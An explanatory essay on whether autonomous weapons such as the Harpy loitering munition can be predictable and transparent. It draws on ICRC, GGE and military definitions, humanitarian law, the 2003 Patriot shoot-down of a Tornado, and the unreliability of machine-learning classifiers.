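# Predictability, transparency and autonomy in autonomous weapons

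## What do autonomy, predictability and transparency mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including the Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition made by the Israeli manufacturer IAI. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then crashes into it. An air-defence radar detects aircraft by transmitting radio pulses, and a receiver can use those pulses to find the transmitter, so the Harpy's crew do not need to know where the radar is. They launch the weapon towards an area where they expect radars to be operating, and when its seeker picks up a transmission that matches a stored radio signature, the aircraft dives on the source. *HARPY* (2025), an IAI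 sales brochure, describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget".

The brochure's description agrees with that of a critic, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In its report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC used anti-radar loitering weapons as an example and pointed out that the user does not know which radar the weapon will attack, where or when it will attack, or whether civilians will be near. With an ordinary guided missile, the user picks the target, time and place at launch, even if the missile takes some minutes to arrive.

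### What people decide and what they leave open

The definition above follows the wording of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the body in Geneva where states discuss these weapons under a United Nations convention. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) compares this wording with the definitions of the United States Department of Defense and the ICRC, which leave out "identify" but are otherwise much the same. Governments and scholars disagree much more about what "autonomy" means.

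The word "can" matters because, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the GGE's Chair told delegates in September 2026 that the test is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that manufacturers generally present loitering munitions as weapons whose operator approves each strike, but that some appear to have a latent ability to strike without approval. On the Chair's reading, such a munition would seem to be an autonomous weapon even if its operators approve every strike.

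The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, or even much computing. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. A drone that navigates by itself does not qualify, and neither does a missile that homes in on a target its user has already picked, or software that only recommends targets to a human.

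Sari writes that people usually choose a category of target and the weapon finds an instance of it. Engineers and users express the category as a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. A Harpy's profile is a radio signature. Other weapons may use a shape, a heat pattern, or the speed and direction of a type of vehicle. Bode and Watts note that a profile can only approximate what the user wants to hit. A radio signature carries no information about who lives near the transmitter.

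According to the Chair's explanation to the GGE, the people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they picked out a particular enemy formation, but not if they specified only a class of objects and left the system to determine which members of it to engage. A Harpy's crew specify only a class. They decide whether to attack, what kind of radar to look for, and which area to search. They leave open which individual radar is attacked, exactly where and when, and what is around it at that moment. How much is left open varies with the weapon. Among the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued, the models for attacking people and armoured vehicles could stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

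### Reliability and two senses of predictability

The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes predictability from reliability, although people often call a weapon "predictable" when they mean that it works. Reliability concerns how often a system fails to do what its designers built it to do. For example, a Harpy whose seeker regularly missed matching transmissions would be unreliable. Predictability concerns what someone can know beforehand about how the system will behave in given circumstances. A munition that often fails to explode, but never does anything else unexpected, is fairly predictable but not very reliable.

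The ICRC then distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and the broad sense is knowing the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. "Predictability of process" and "predictability of outcome" are clearer names. For example, an engineer may be able to predict the process, that a Harpy will dive on a given signature and ignore all others. To predict the outcome, a commander would have to know that tonight's launch will destroy the radar on a certain hill, with nobody else near it.

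The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A good mine is highly reliable and its process is very predictable, since it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. But the people who lay it don't know who will step on it or when, and the ICRC attributes the indiscriminate effects of mines to this uncertainty about the outcome. A more reliable trigger would not have solved this problem. States banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

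The report calls predictability of process a "sub-component" of predictability of outcome. This is not quite right logically, because either can exist without the other. The mine works by a predictable process, but its outcome is hard to predict. A crew with long experience of a device, meanwhile, may know what it will do even if none of them can explain how it works. It is safer to treat the two kinds of predictability as separate but often related.

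Bode and Watts instead distinguish technical from operational predictability, drawing on the work of Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military technology. Technical predictability is a system's ability to perform a task as accurately as it did in testing, which is close to what the ICRC calls reliability. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions, and it depends partly on the surroundings and the enemy. Two experts who both call a weapon "predictable" may therefore be making quite different claims.

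For most existing autonomous weapons, the process is easier to understand than the outcome is to predict, because the weapons run on simple rules that engineers wrote. With machine learning, engineers instead give a computer many examples, such as labelled pictures of tanks and lorries, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. The resulting rule is spread across those numbers, often millions of them, and frequently no one can work out what it is by inspecting them. Users of a weapon that relies on such a program cannot be sure of the outcome, as with a mine or a Harpy, and they may not understand the process either.

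### Transparency and the words around it

Transparency has an even wider range of meanings. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of military AI, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which concerns what a military's own operators can know about how a system functions, from external transparency, which is the disclosure of such information to other states or the public. Armed forces are much more willing to promise internal transparency. This is also the kind that bears on predictability, so transparency here means that the people responsible for a system can see how it works and what choices it makes.

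Several neighbouring terms name more specific things:

- **Understandability** is relative to a person. It is the degree to which this operator or that commander, with the training they actually have, can grasp how the system works. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs it with predictability: a system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons.
- **Explainability** is the degree to which people can get an accurate, usable reason for what the system did or will do. Marijan notes that such a reason need not cover every calculation. "It dived because the signal matched this stored signature" is a perfectly good explanation of a Harpy.
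- **Traceability** is the recording and keeping of inputs, outputs and actions, so that somebody can reconstruct an event.

A weapon can be transparent in one of these senses but not in another. A manufacturer could release all of a weapon's code, yet the sergeant who launches it might still not understand how it works. A weapon that logs each camera image and each output of its recognition software is traceable, because investigators can replay an attack second by second, but it is not explainable if no one can say why the software identified a lorry as a tank.

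The reasons people cannot see into a system also vary. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* lists deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a "cognitive mismatch", meaning roughly that the program computes in a way that does not correspond to any human reasoning. Disclosure solves the first problem and training solves the second, but neither does much about the mismatch, which is what people usually have in mind when they call a machine-learning system a black box.

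Which property matters depends on who is asking, and when.

| Who | When | What they need to know | What serves them most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or tester | Before the weapon enters service | Why the software misreads certain signals, so that they can correct it | Explainability, predictability of process |
| Commander | Before launch | What the weapon may hit in this area during these hours | Predictability of outcome |
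| Operator | Before and during the attack | Whether the weapon is working normally, and whether to stop it | Understandability |
| Investigator | After the attack | What the sensors registered and what the weapon then did | Traceability, then explainability |

The operator's place in this scheme is less certain than the others. Supervising a weapon requires awareness of the situation and the time and means to intervene, and a fire-and-forget weapon may offer little of any of these. There is also dispute about how far down the chain of command explanations are useful. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they help designers and troubleshooters far more than the soldiers who deploy a weapon, and that the question does not arise for most current autonomous weapons, including anti-radiation missiles, because they use no AI.

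### The legal rules and the forum

Much of the pressure to make weapons predictable comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and especially from three of its rules.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

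With a Harpy, the rule of distinction is easier to satisfy than the rule of proportionality. The ICRC's position paper classes military radars as military objectives by their nature, so a signature that matches only military radars largely satisfies distinction. The signature has to be specific because airports and weather services use radar too. Proportionality depends on who is near the radar when the weapon strikes, and the crew do not know which radar that will be. Both rules require somebody to judge what the attack will do before it happens.

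Another check, called a legal review, takes place before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers have to rely on what designers and testers can tell them about how the weapon will behave, so the review is harder when the system is difficult to understand.

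States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's parties set up the GGE, which works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. At the opening meeting in March 2026, its Chair said the group's task for the year was to "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument" and to report to the treaty's Review Conference in November (United Nations, 2026). The draft elements are called the "rolling text" because the Chair revised them repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the GGE finished its report in September, and the Review Conference then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status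 remains unsettled.

### The puzzle

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and governments, lawyers and engineers often ask for something similar. Yet an air force buys a Harpy because it does not know beforehand where the enemy's radars will be when they start transmitting. If the crew knew which radar would transmit, where and when, they could send an ordinary missile. Users seem to need such a weapon to decide only what they do not know in advance. How, then, can a weapon be both autonomous and predictable?

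## Does asking for predictability contradict autonomy?

The argument that no weapon can be both autonomous and predictable runs as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon chooses among options that its user has not fixed.
2. Users cannot fully predict what they have not fixed.
3. So a weapon that its user can fully predict is not autonomous. It is merely automatic, like a thermostat.
4. A weapon that announced its choice in advance would have nothing left to choose.
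5. So anyone who requires an autonomous weapon to be predictable, or to disclose its choices beforehand, is in effect requiring it not to be autonomous.

If this is right, some prominent positions make no sense. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2026) called the group's definition of autonomous weapons essential and supported the draft's requirements that these weapons be predictable and explainable. The ICRC wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, so it must think others could meet those requirements.

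The argument depends on premises 1, 2 and 4, and there is something wrong with each of them.

### Does an autonomous weapon choose?

Sari points out that selecting something ordinarily means choosing it from among alternatives. That requires a set of candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer one. A Harpy selects in this undemanding sense when it matches a signal to its stored signature. A landmine makes no comparison and goes off under whatever presses on it, so Sari excludes mines from the category of autonomous weapons, while the ICRC includes them. On the ICRC's view, premise 1 is false, because at least one kind of autonomous weapon makes no choices.

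A defender of the argument can set mines aside, as many delegations to the GGE do. The words "has not fixed" are harder to defend, because users of autonomous weapons fix a great deal. Sari describes target selection in NATO forces as a process of elimination, in which staff start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it by applying one criterion after another. Near the end of this process, an autonomous weapon matches an object against a profile that people have already set. Sari thinks it unrealistic, for now, to expect a weapon to run the whole process, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre and would have to assess how reliable its sources are.

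How much the user leaves open is also a matter of degree. Sari gives the example of the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. If the crew fire it at a radar they have already identified, it refines its point of impact but does not select a target. If a crew instead let a missile's seeker lock on to any radar of a certain type within a search area, the missile begins to select its target. The area might hold one such radar or fifty, and the crew's knowledge of which one the missile will hit declines gradually as the number rises.

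Premise 1 is therefore true only in a modest form: most autonomous weapons settle some things that their users left open.

### Fixing a choice and knowing it

Premise 2 is mistaken because someone can know what a choice will be without fixing it. Suppose a driver sets a satellite navigation device for the next town and lets it choose the route. If there is only one road, the driver knows which route the device will choose, despite not having fixed it. Likewise, if a crew launches a Harpy over an area that they know contains a single radar, which transmits every night, they can predict the target although they never designated it.

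An autonomous weapon's software uses a rule to turn the circumstances its sensors register into an action. Unless the designers have added a random element, someone who knows both the rule and the circumstances, and has time to do the calculation, can predict the action without having decided it in advance. A user who has the time but cannot predict the action must therefore lack knowledge of the rule or the circumstances.

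A Harpy's crew know well enough what rule the weapon uses to select a target, but they don't know the circumstances in which it will apply that rule. *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, guidance that the multinational military programme MCDC produced in 2013 and 2014, similarly attributes the unpredictability to the environment rather than the machine. When software has been trained on examples, its users may not know the rule either. The fact that a weapon selects the target doesn't by itself imply either kind of ignorance.

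The same distinction undermines premise 4, which extends the argument to transparency. A Harpy's designers could publish its full targeting rule before launch, stating that it will dive on any transmission that matches a given signature inside a given area. The weapon would still have to select a target, because no one knows which transmissions will occur. Another version might have a data link that shows an operator, ten seconds before the dive, which radar the software has selected. Displaying the selection does not undo it. An operator who can call off the dive has some control, but on the GGE Chair's reading the weapon is still autonomous if it can also strike without approval.

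Before launch, nobody has enough information to say which particular radar the weapon will hit, even if the designers disclose every line of code.

### Definitions that include unpredictability

Why does the argument sound right all the same? One reason is that some definitions make unpredictability part of what "autonomous" means.

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine manual *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) defines an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, and adds that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. It says that although the overall activity of an autonomous unmanned aircraft "will be predictable, individual actions ...". The Ministry has since replaced the manual with a more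 general one, *UK Air Power (JDP 0-30)*, so the wording is evidence of how the Ministry defined autonomy in 2017, not of current British doctrine.

This definition is very demanding. In the same manual, the Ministry stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that the UK had no intention of developing them. It also warned that manufacturers often call systems autonomous that the British armed forces would consider automated. On this view, a Harpy would be an automated weapon because it follows predefined rules.

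Others distinguish autonomous from automated systems by their ability to learn. CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American security, describes systems that keep learning from their surroundings as non-deterministic and "potentially unpredictable". It classes the Harpy as automated because the weapon cannot learn or change the rules of its mission, even though it can search for radars for up to nine hours without supervision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports a similar pattern in the academic literature, where writers usually use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to teach themselves.

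According to the Hungarian site Corvinák, Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used "automated" for systems that work in a structured environment and "autonomous" for those that can work in a dynamic, less predictable one.

If autonomy means that a system's actions are unpredictable, then demanding to predict every action of an autonomous system is a contradiction. Under the British definition, however, only individual actions "may" be unpredictable, while the overall activity "will be" predictable. A commander who asked for predictable results, without insisting on foreseeing each manoeuvre, could consistently accept that definition.

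The British definition of "automated" also has a problem, because it assumes that knowing a system's rules makes its output predictable. People can know the rules a landmine follows without being able to predict its output.

Firlej and Taeihagh doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. They list three things that influence where a machine falls: how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how it responds to the various decisions its mission requires. A weapon can also be autonomous in some functions but not others. Their example is a Samsung sentry gun that detects targets by itself, using motion sensors, but has no autonomy in moving, navigating or firing. Step 3 of the argument assumes that a weapon must be either autonomous or merely automatic, but this gun is partly autonomous and partly automatic.

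### Definitions that turn on human intervention

The definitions that matter most in law and diplomacy do not mention unpredictability. A 2023 United States directive, which Sari quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The ICRC's definition is almost the same. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the wording that the GGE adopted in September 2026, which covers any combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by a human operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

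Even if an engineer could calculate every action of such a weapon in advance, the weapon would still be autonomous if it could select and engage targets without human intervention. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS added that a human operator setting the target parameters does not by itself exclude a weapon from the definition. Users can therefore narrow those parameters to better predict what the weapon will do, and it can still count as autonomous.

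| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Harpy autonomous? | Does a demand for predictability contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | It understands intent and decides on a course of action | No | Only if the demand covers every individual action |
| CEPA | It learns and changes its own range of outputs | No | Yes, so far as learning makes its actions unpredictable |
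| Heyns | It can work in a dynamic, less predictable environment | Arguably | Only if the demand extends to everything in that environment |
| US directive, ICRC and GGE | It selects and engages targets without human intervention | Yes | No |

Past a certain point, more predictability does end autonomy, even on the GGE's definition. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, records Bangladesh's view that human control should extend beyond a category of targets to the specific targets, which Bangladesh argued would enhance predictability. It surely would, but the GGE's definition excludes a weapon when the people responsible for the attack have determined its specific target. Bangladesh's position is a coherent case for limiting armed forces to weapons that are not autonomous, but it does not show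 how to make an autonomous weapon more predictable while keeping it autonomous.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations, and found that they emphasise different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different approaches to the ethical and legal problems. Under its 2017 definition, for instance, the British government could promise never to develop autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had. Yet by then the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, had been in service for 37 years. Sari notes that it carries out every step from searching for a threat to confirming that it has destroyed it, with no operator input during the engagement.

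However, the label doesn't affect what these weapons do. If everyone agreed to call the Harpy automated, its crew would know no more than they do now about which radar it will hit.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Chess shows how someone can predict a result without predicting the actions that produce it. The Elo rating system estimates how well one player will do against another from the difference *D* between their ratings. The expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a program's rating is 800 points above its opponent's, its expected score is about 0.99. The program's owner can be very confident that it will win while having little idea what it will play next.

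The owner also knows that every move will be legal and that the program is very unlikely to give away its queen for nothing. Similarly, a Harpy's crew cannot say which radar it will attack, but they can say that, if the weapon works properly, it will stay within its search area and dive only on a matching signal. Foreseeing the range of things a system might do is different from foreseeing exactly what it will do, and users often need to know the range.

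The owner does not need certainty either. A score of 99 points in every 100 games is enough for almost any purpose, even though the owner cannot say which game will go wrong. Soldiers have long accepted this kind of uncertainty in ordinary weapons. A gunner who fires an unguided shell knows roughly how far from the aiming point it may land, but not exactly where. Nobody concludes from this that artillery is autonomous, or that it is contradictory to ask for predictable artillery. The argument at the start of this section holds only if "predictable" means fully predictable, a standard that hardly any weapon meets.

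An opponent who could predict the program's moves would find it much easier to beat, so the owner wants to be able to predict its behavior without the opponent being able to do so. Armed forces want the same of their weapons. An enemy who knows which signals attract a Harpy can switch off the radar or set up a decoy transmitter. The designers of an uncrewed aircraft might even have it choose at random among several safe routes. Its operators would then know that every possible route was acceptable, but neither they nor the enemy would know which one it would take.

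Armed forces cannot always make a weapon more predictable to its user than to the enemy. The enemy knows things the user does not, such as where its radars are, when they will transmit and who lives beside them. If it also learned the Harpy's rule for choosing targets, it could sometimes predict the strike better than the crew who launched the weapon.

CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the game of Go, inferring that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable" because game-playing programs had surprised even their own developers. But those surprises were about particular moves. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its developers could not have listed its moves beforehand, though they had good reason to expect it to do well. It won four of the five games, and its one loss shows that a forecast of the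 result can also fail.

Outcomes are also easier to predict in chess and Go than in war. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, the only results are a win, a draw or a loss, and there are no bystanders. A commander who correctly predicts that a weapon will destroy a radar has predicted the equivalent of a win, but the law also requires the commander to consider whether the strike will kill nearby civilians.

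### What is left of the argument

The chess program still leaves one difficulty, since it is useful to its owner partly because the owner cannot always predict its next move. Someone who could always predict the move could play it themselves and be just as strong without the program.

Suppose a single enemy radar is operating at one of several possible sites. A crew can send an ordinary missile to one site, or launch a weapon that searches all of the sites and always finds the radar. Let *p* be the probability that the radar is at the site the crew think likeliest. A missile sent there succeeds with probability *p* and the searching weapon succeeds with probability 1, so delegating the choice of site raises the probability of success by 1 − *p*. This is also the probability that the crew would be wrong if they had to predict, before launch, which site the searching weapon would strike.

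If the crew are 90 per cent sure of the site, letting the weapon choose raises their chance of picking the right one by only ten percentage points. If there are ten equally likely sites, they would name the wrong one nine times out of ten, so they gain ninety points. In this model, the benefit of delegating the choice equals the unpredictability of the single strike. Better testing and clearer explanations cannot remove that unpredictability, because a crew who knew more beforehand would have less reason to delegate.

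This trade-off is real, but narrower than the one in the original argument. It concerns only which radar the weapon hits, and the crew may be able to foresee everything else that matters. If all ten sites are on empty hilltops, they know that no bystander will die, whichever one the weapon attacks. If one site is next to a hospital, there is a one in ten chance that the weapon will strike there. The crew could avoid that risk by removing the site from the search area, and would lose only a tenth of their chance of success. They are more like an officer commanding soldiers than a pilot controlling an aircraft, because an officer also has to foresee the results of an order without foreseeing every step.

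The trade-off also grows as conditions change. In the GGE debate, Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer the system operates. For example, what a crew knew about the ten sites at dusk may be less accurate by morning.

The trade-off also doesn't apply to everything that people delegate. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 manual gives several reasons for automating functions on an aircraft, including lighter workloads, greater reliability and faster decisions, and none of these requires the user to be ignorant of anything. A ship's officers know exactly what they want a Phalanx gun to do about an incoming missile, but they delegate the task because they could not react in time. When speed is the only benefit, designers can make the weapon as predictable as they like without making it less useful.

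### How much predictability should states require?

If predictability comes in degrees, somebody has to decide how much is enough. The American ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) treated this as the main question in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a talk to the states that belong to the CCW. Wallach argued that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that anything else is predictable to a degree that one could in theory express as a probability. He defined a weapon's predictability as meaning that, within the limits of its task, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result". This definition combines predictability of process with predictability of outcome, so it is hard to apply to a mine, whose process is predictable but whose outcome is not.

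Wallach expected autonomous weapons to do badly on this test. He regarded them as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in ways nobody foresaw, and he thought a system that kept learning on the battlefield would be impossible to retest. He also wanted states to weight the chance of a bad event by its consequences. Suppose a machine gun and a nuclear missile each have one chance in 10,000 of attacking the wrong target, and that such an attack would kill ten people with the gun and 100,000 with the missile. The two weapons are equally predictable, but the expected toll per use is 0.001 deaths for the gun and ten for the missile.

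Wallach concluded from this that states must prohibit autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads, and that it would be foolhardy to deploy a system that can alter its own programming. More generally, he concluded that states should adopt a broad prohibition, perhaps with a few exceptions.

Wallach's question is better than asking whether predictability contradicts autonomy, because it allows for a weapon that is both autonomous and too unpredictable to use. His reasons support his specific conclusions quite well, but they do not support the broad prohibition. A Phalanx or a Harpy does not learn or rewrite its rules, so much of what he said about adaptive systems does not apply to it. He also warned that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants, but he did not compare it with weapons that soldiers aim themselves, which will also occasionally kill non-combatants.

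The multiplication is also difficult, because nobody can estimate the probability of a bad event very well if nobody can test these systems thoroughly. The problem is worst for what Wallach called "black swans", unlikely disasters that planners do not recognise as possible. His test works best where the potential harm is so large that a rough estimate of the probability is enough, as with nuclear weapons. It is much less useful for a loitering munition with a small warhead, and he did not propose a threshold.

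Some specialists doubt that requiring predictability would achieve much, even if weapons met the requirement. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written remarks for the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, called a focus on predictability "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". One reason Conroy gives is that the requirement is open to interpretation, since what counts as predictable enough probably depends on who decides and their military objectives. The other is that, in Conroy's view, humans in the loop meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts, and the AI "did exactly as asked".

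Conroy is right that predictability does not make an attack humane. A commander who knows what a weapon will do can use that knowledge to kill civilians. But the remarks include no specific incidents or figures, and the harms that people planned do not show how many others happened because a system did something unexpected. The examples also involve a human in the loop, who approves or directs each use of force, so the weapons are not acting without human intervention. Predictability probably matters less when a person sees the target before every strike. It still has some value against deliberate harm, because commanders who could foresee a result will find it harder to pass it off as an accident.

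Much of what Conroy recommended amounts to predictability, though in different terms. Conroy argued that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to take responsibility for it, and that people must be able to vouch for its behaviour once they can no longer intervene. Conroy cited ships' close-in guns as proof that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours.

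The most demanding recommendation is that armed forces invest heavily in digital models of the civilian environment and update them in real time. In the notation used earlier, this would improve their knowledge of *s*, the circumstances, rather than *f*, the rule. A crew that knew who currently lived near each radar site could foresee much more about a Harpy's strike without any change to the Harpy.

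## What makes a weapon's choices hard to predict, and how far can testing help?

People may not know a weapon's rule, or the circumstances it will meet, for several reasons, a few of which apply even to landmines. Testing can help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

### The surroundings, the task and the other machines

The most general cause of unpredictability is that the surroundings set the weapon off, as with a mine or the radar-seeking Harpy. The ICRC concluded in 2019 that all autonomous weapons will therefore always be somewhat unpredictable. Testing the weapon doesn't help, because nobody can learn on a firing range who uses a path or which radar is transmitting.

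A complex task also makes a weapon harder to predict, even when engineers wrote every line of the software. Suppose a program's decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an object is descending, is hot, or has answered a radio query. Ten conditions can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. The engineers may fully understand each condition without having considered most of the situations the program could meet.

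A weapon is also harder to predict the more things it can do, as the ICRC noted. A gun that can only fire or hold its fire is easier to predict than an aircraft that also picks its route, angle of attack and order of targets. A mine checks one condition and can do one thing, so complexity hardly affects its predictability.

Connecting several systems multiplies the combinations again, and often no single team has tested the whole system. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that merges sensor data and assigns targets should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets by itself. One of its examples is Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, which takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare receivers, and civilian reports sent through chatbots. Ukraine also flies about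 400 types of drone.

Testing each component separately is not enough, because a system can fail even when every component works as its makers intended. Suppose a civilian wrongly reports an armoured vehicle in a farmyard, software merges the report with a blurred satellite picture, and a drone sent to search for anything shaped like an armoured vehicle hits a tractor. CSIS does not report an accident of this kind, and in a typical Ukrainian strike a commander still decides whether to engage. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for American testers, includes "emergent behavior" among the things to test, meaning behaviour that arises when parts interact and that no part shows alone.

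### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery, which consists of a radar, a control computer and missile launchers, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew launched a missile in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

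The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, explains how the computer misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" query, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically replies with a code. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad, and a descending aircraft that gave no reply could satisfy them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

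Several things had to go wrong together. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have displayed. The battery could also have used a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft answered, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning aircraft, which did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

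The crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little effort teaching them to recognise a false alarm. According to the board, the aircraft's flight path was changing, so the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited.

No component of the Patriot seems to have malfunctioned. The computer applied its criteria correctly, and an engineer with a list of those criteria could have predicted that it would misclassify a descending aircraft with a dead transponder. The crew did not expect the error because they did not know the criteria and had no reason to doubt the symbol on their screen. The ICRC calls such over-trust "automation bias".

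The inquiry says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without a full connection to its headquarters. The crew decided to fire, so the accident is evidence about the classification of targets rather than about weapons that fire without approval. But it gives little reassurance about such weapons, because a fully automatic launch would have relied on the same classification and removed the only people who might have questioned it.

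The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), also lists a US Navy aircraft that a Patriot system misclassified in the same war. The crew again approved the launch, and the pilot died. These two accidents show that software can behave in dangerous and surprising ways without any machine learning. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of aircraft the batteries classified correctly.

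The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed possible causes of failure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the list as including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and failures in the interaction between people and machines. The Tornado accident involved at least three of these.

### Rules that nobody wrote

After the accident, investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and say what was wrong with them. A classifier that has learned from examples has no such list of criteria to read, and any feature that helped it fit the labelled pictures may have become part of its rule. If most of the tanks in those pictures are on dirt tracks and most of the lorries are on paved roads, the program may learn to rely partly on the road surface. It would then do very well on other pictures from the same collection, and its designers might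 not know that it would mistake a lorry on a farm track for a tank.

The ICRC pointed out that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context, so it sometimes makes errors that a human never would. Operators can often anticipate a colleague's errors, such as confusing two similar vehicles in fog, because they would be prone to the same ones, but they cannot anticipate a classifier's errors in this way.

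Relying on the wrong feature does the most harm under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those in which engineers trained and tested the system. Objects may look different because of snow, smoke, battle damage or a new camera angle. They may also be more or less common than they were in training and testing, which can matter just as much.

Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for tanks (these figures are invented). If testers show it equal numbers of each, 95 out of every 96 objects it labels as tanks will be tanks. If a weapon then uses it over a road with 100 lorries for every tank, its error rates are the same, but for each tank on the road it will on average label 0.95 tanks and one lorry as tanks. Slightly more than half of the objects it labels as tanks will therefore be lorries.

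Researchers have measured how changes in appearance affect the accuracy of civilian image-recognition software. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley made a new test set by copying, as closely as they could, the method used to build ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Programs trained on the original photographs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones. In the same year, a group at MIT published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 40 to 45 percentage points on this set.

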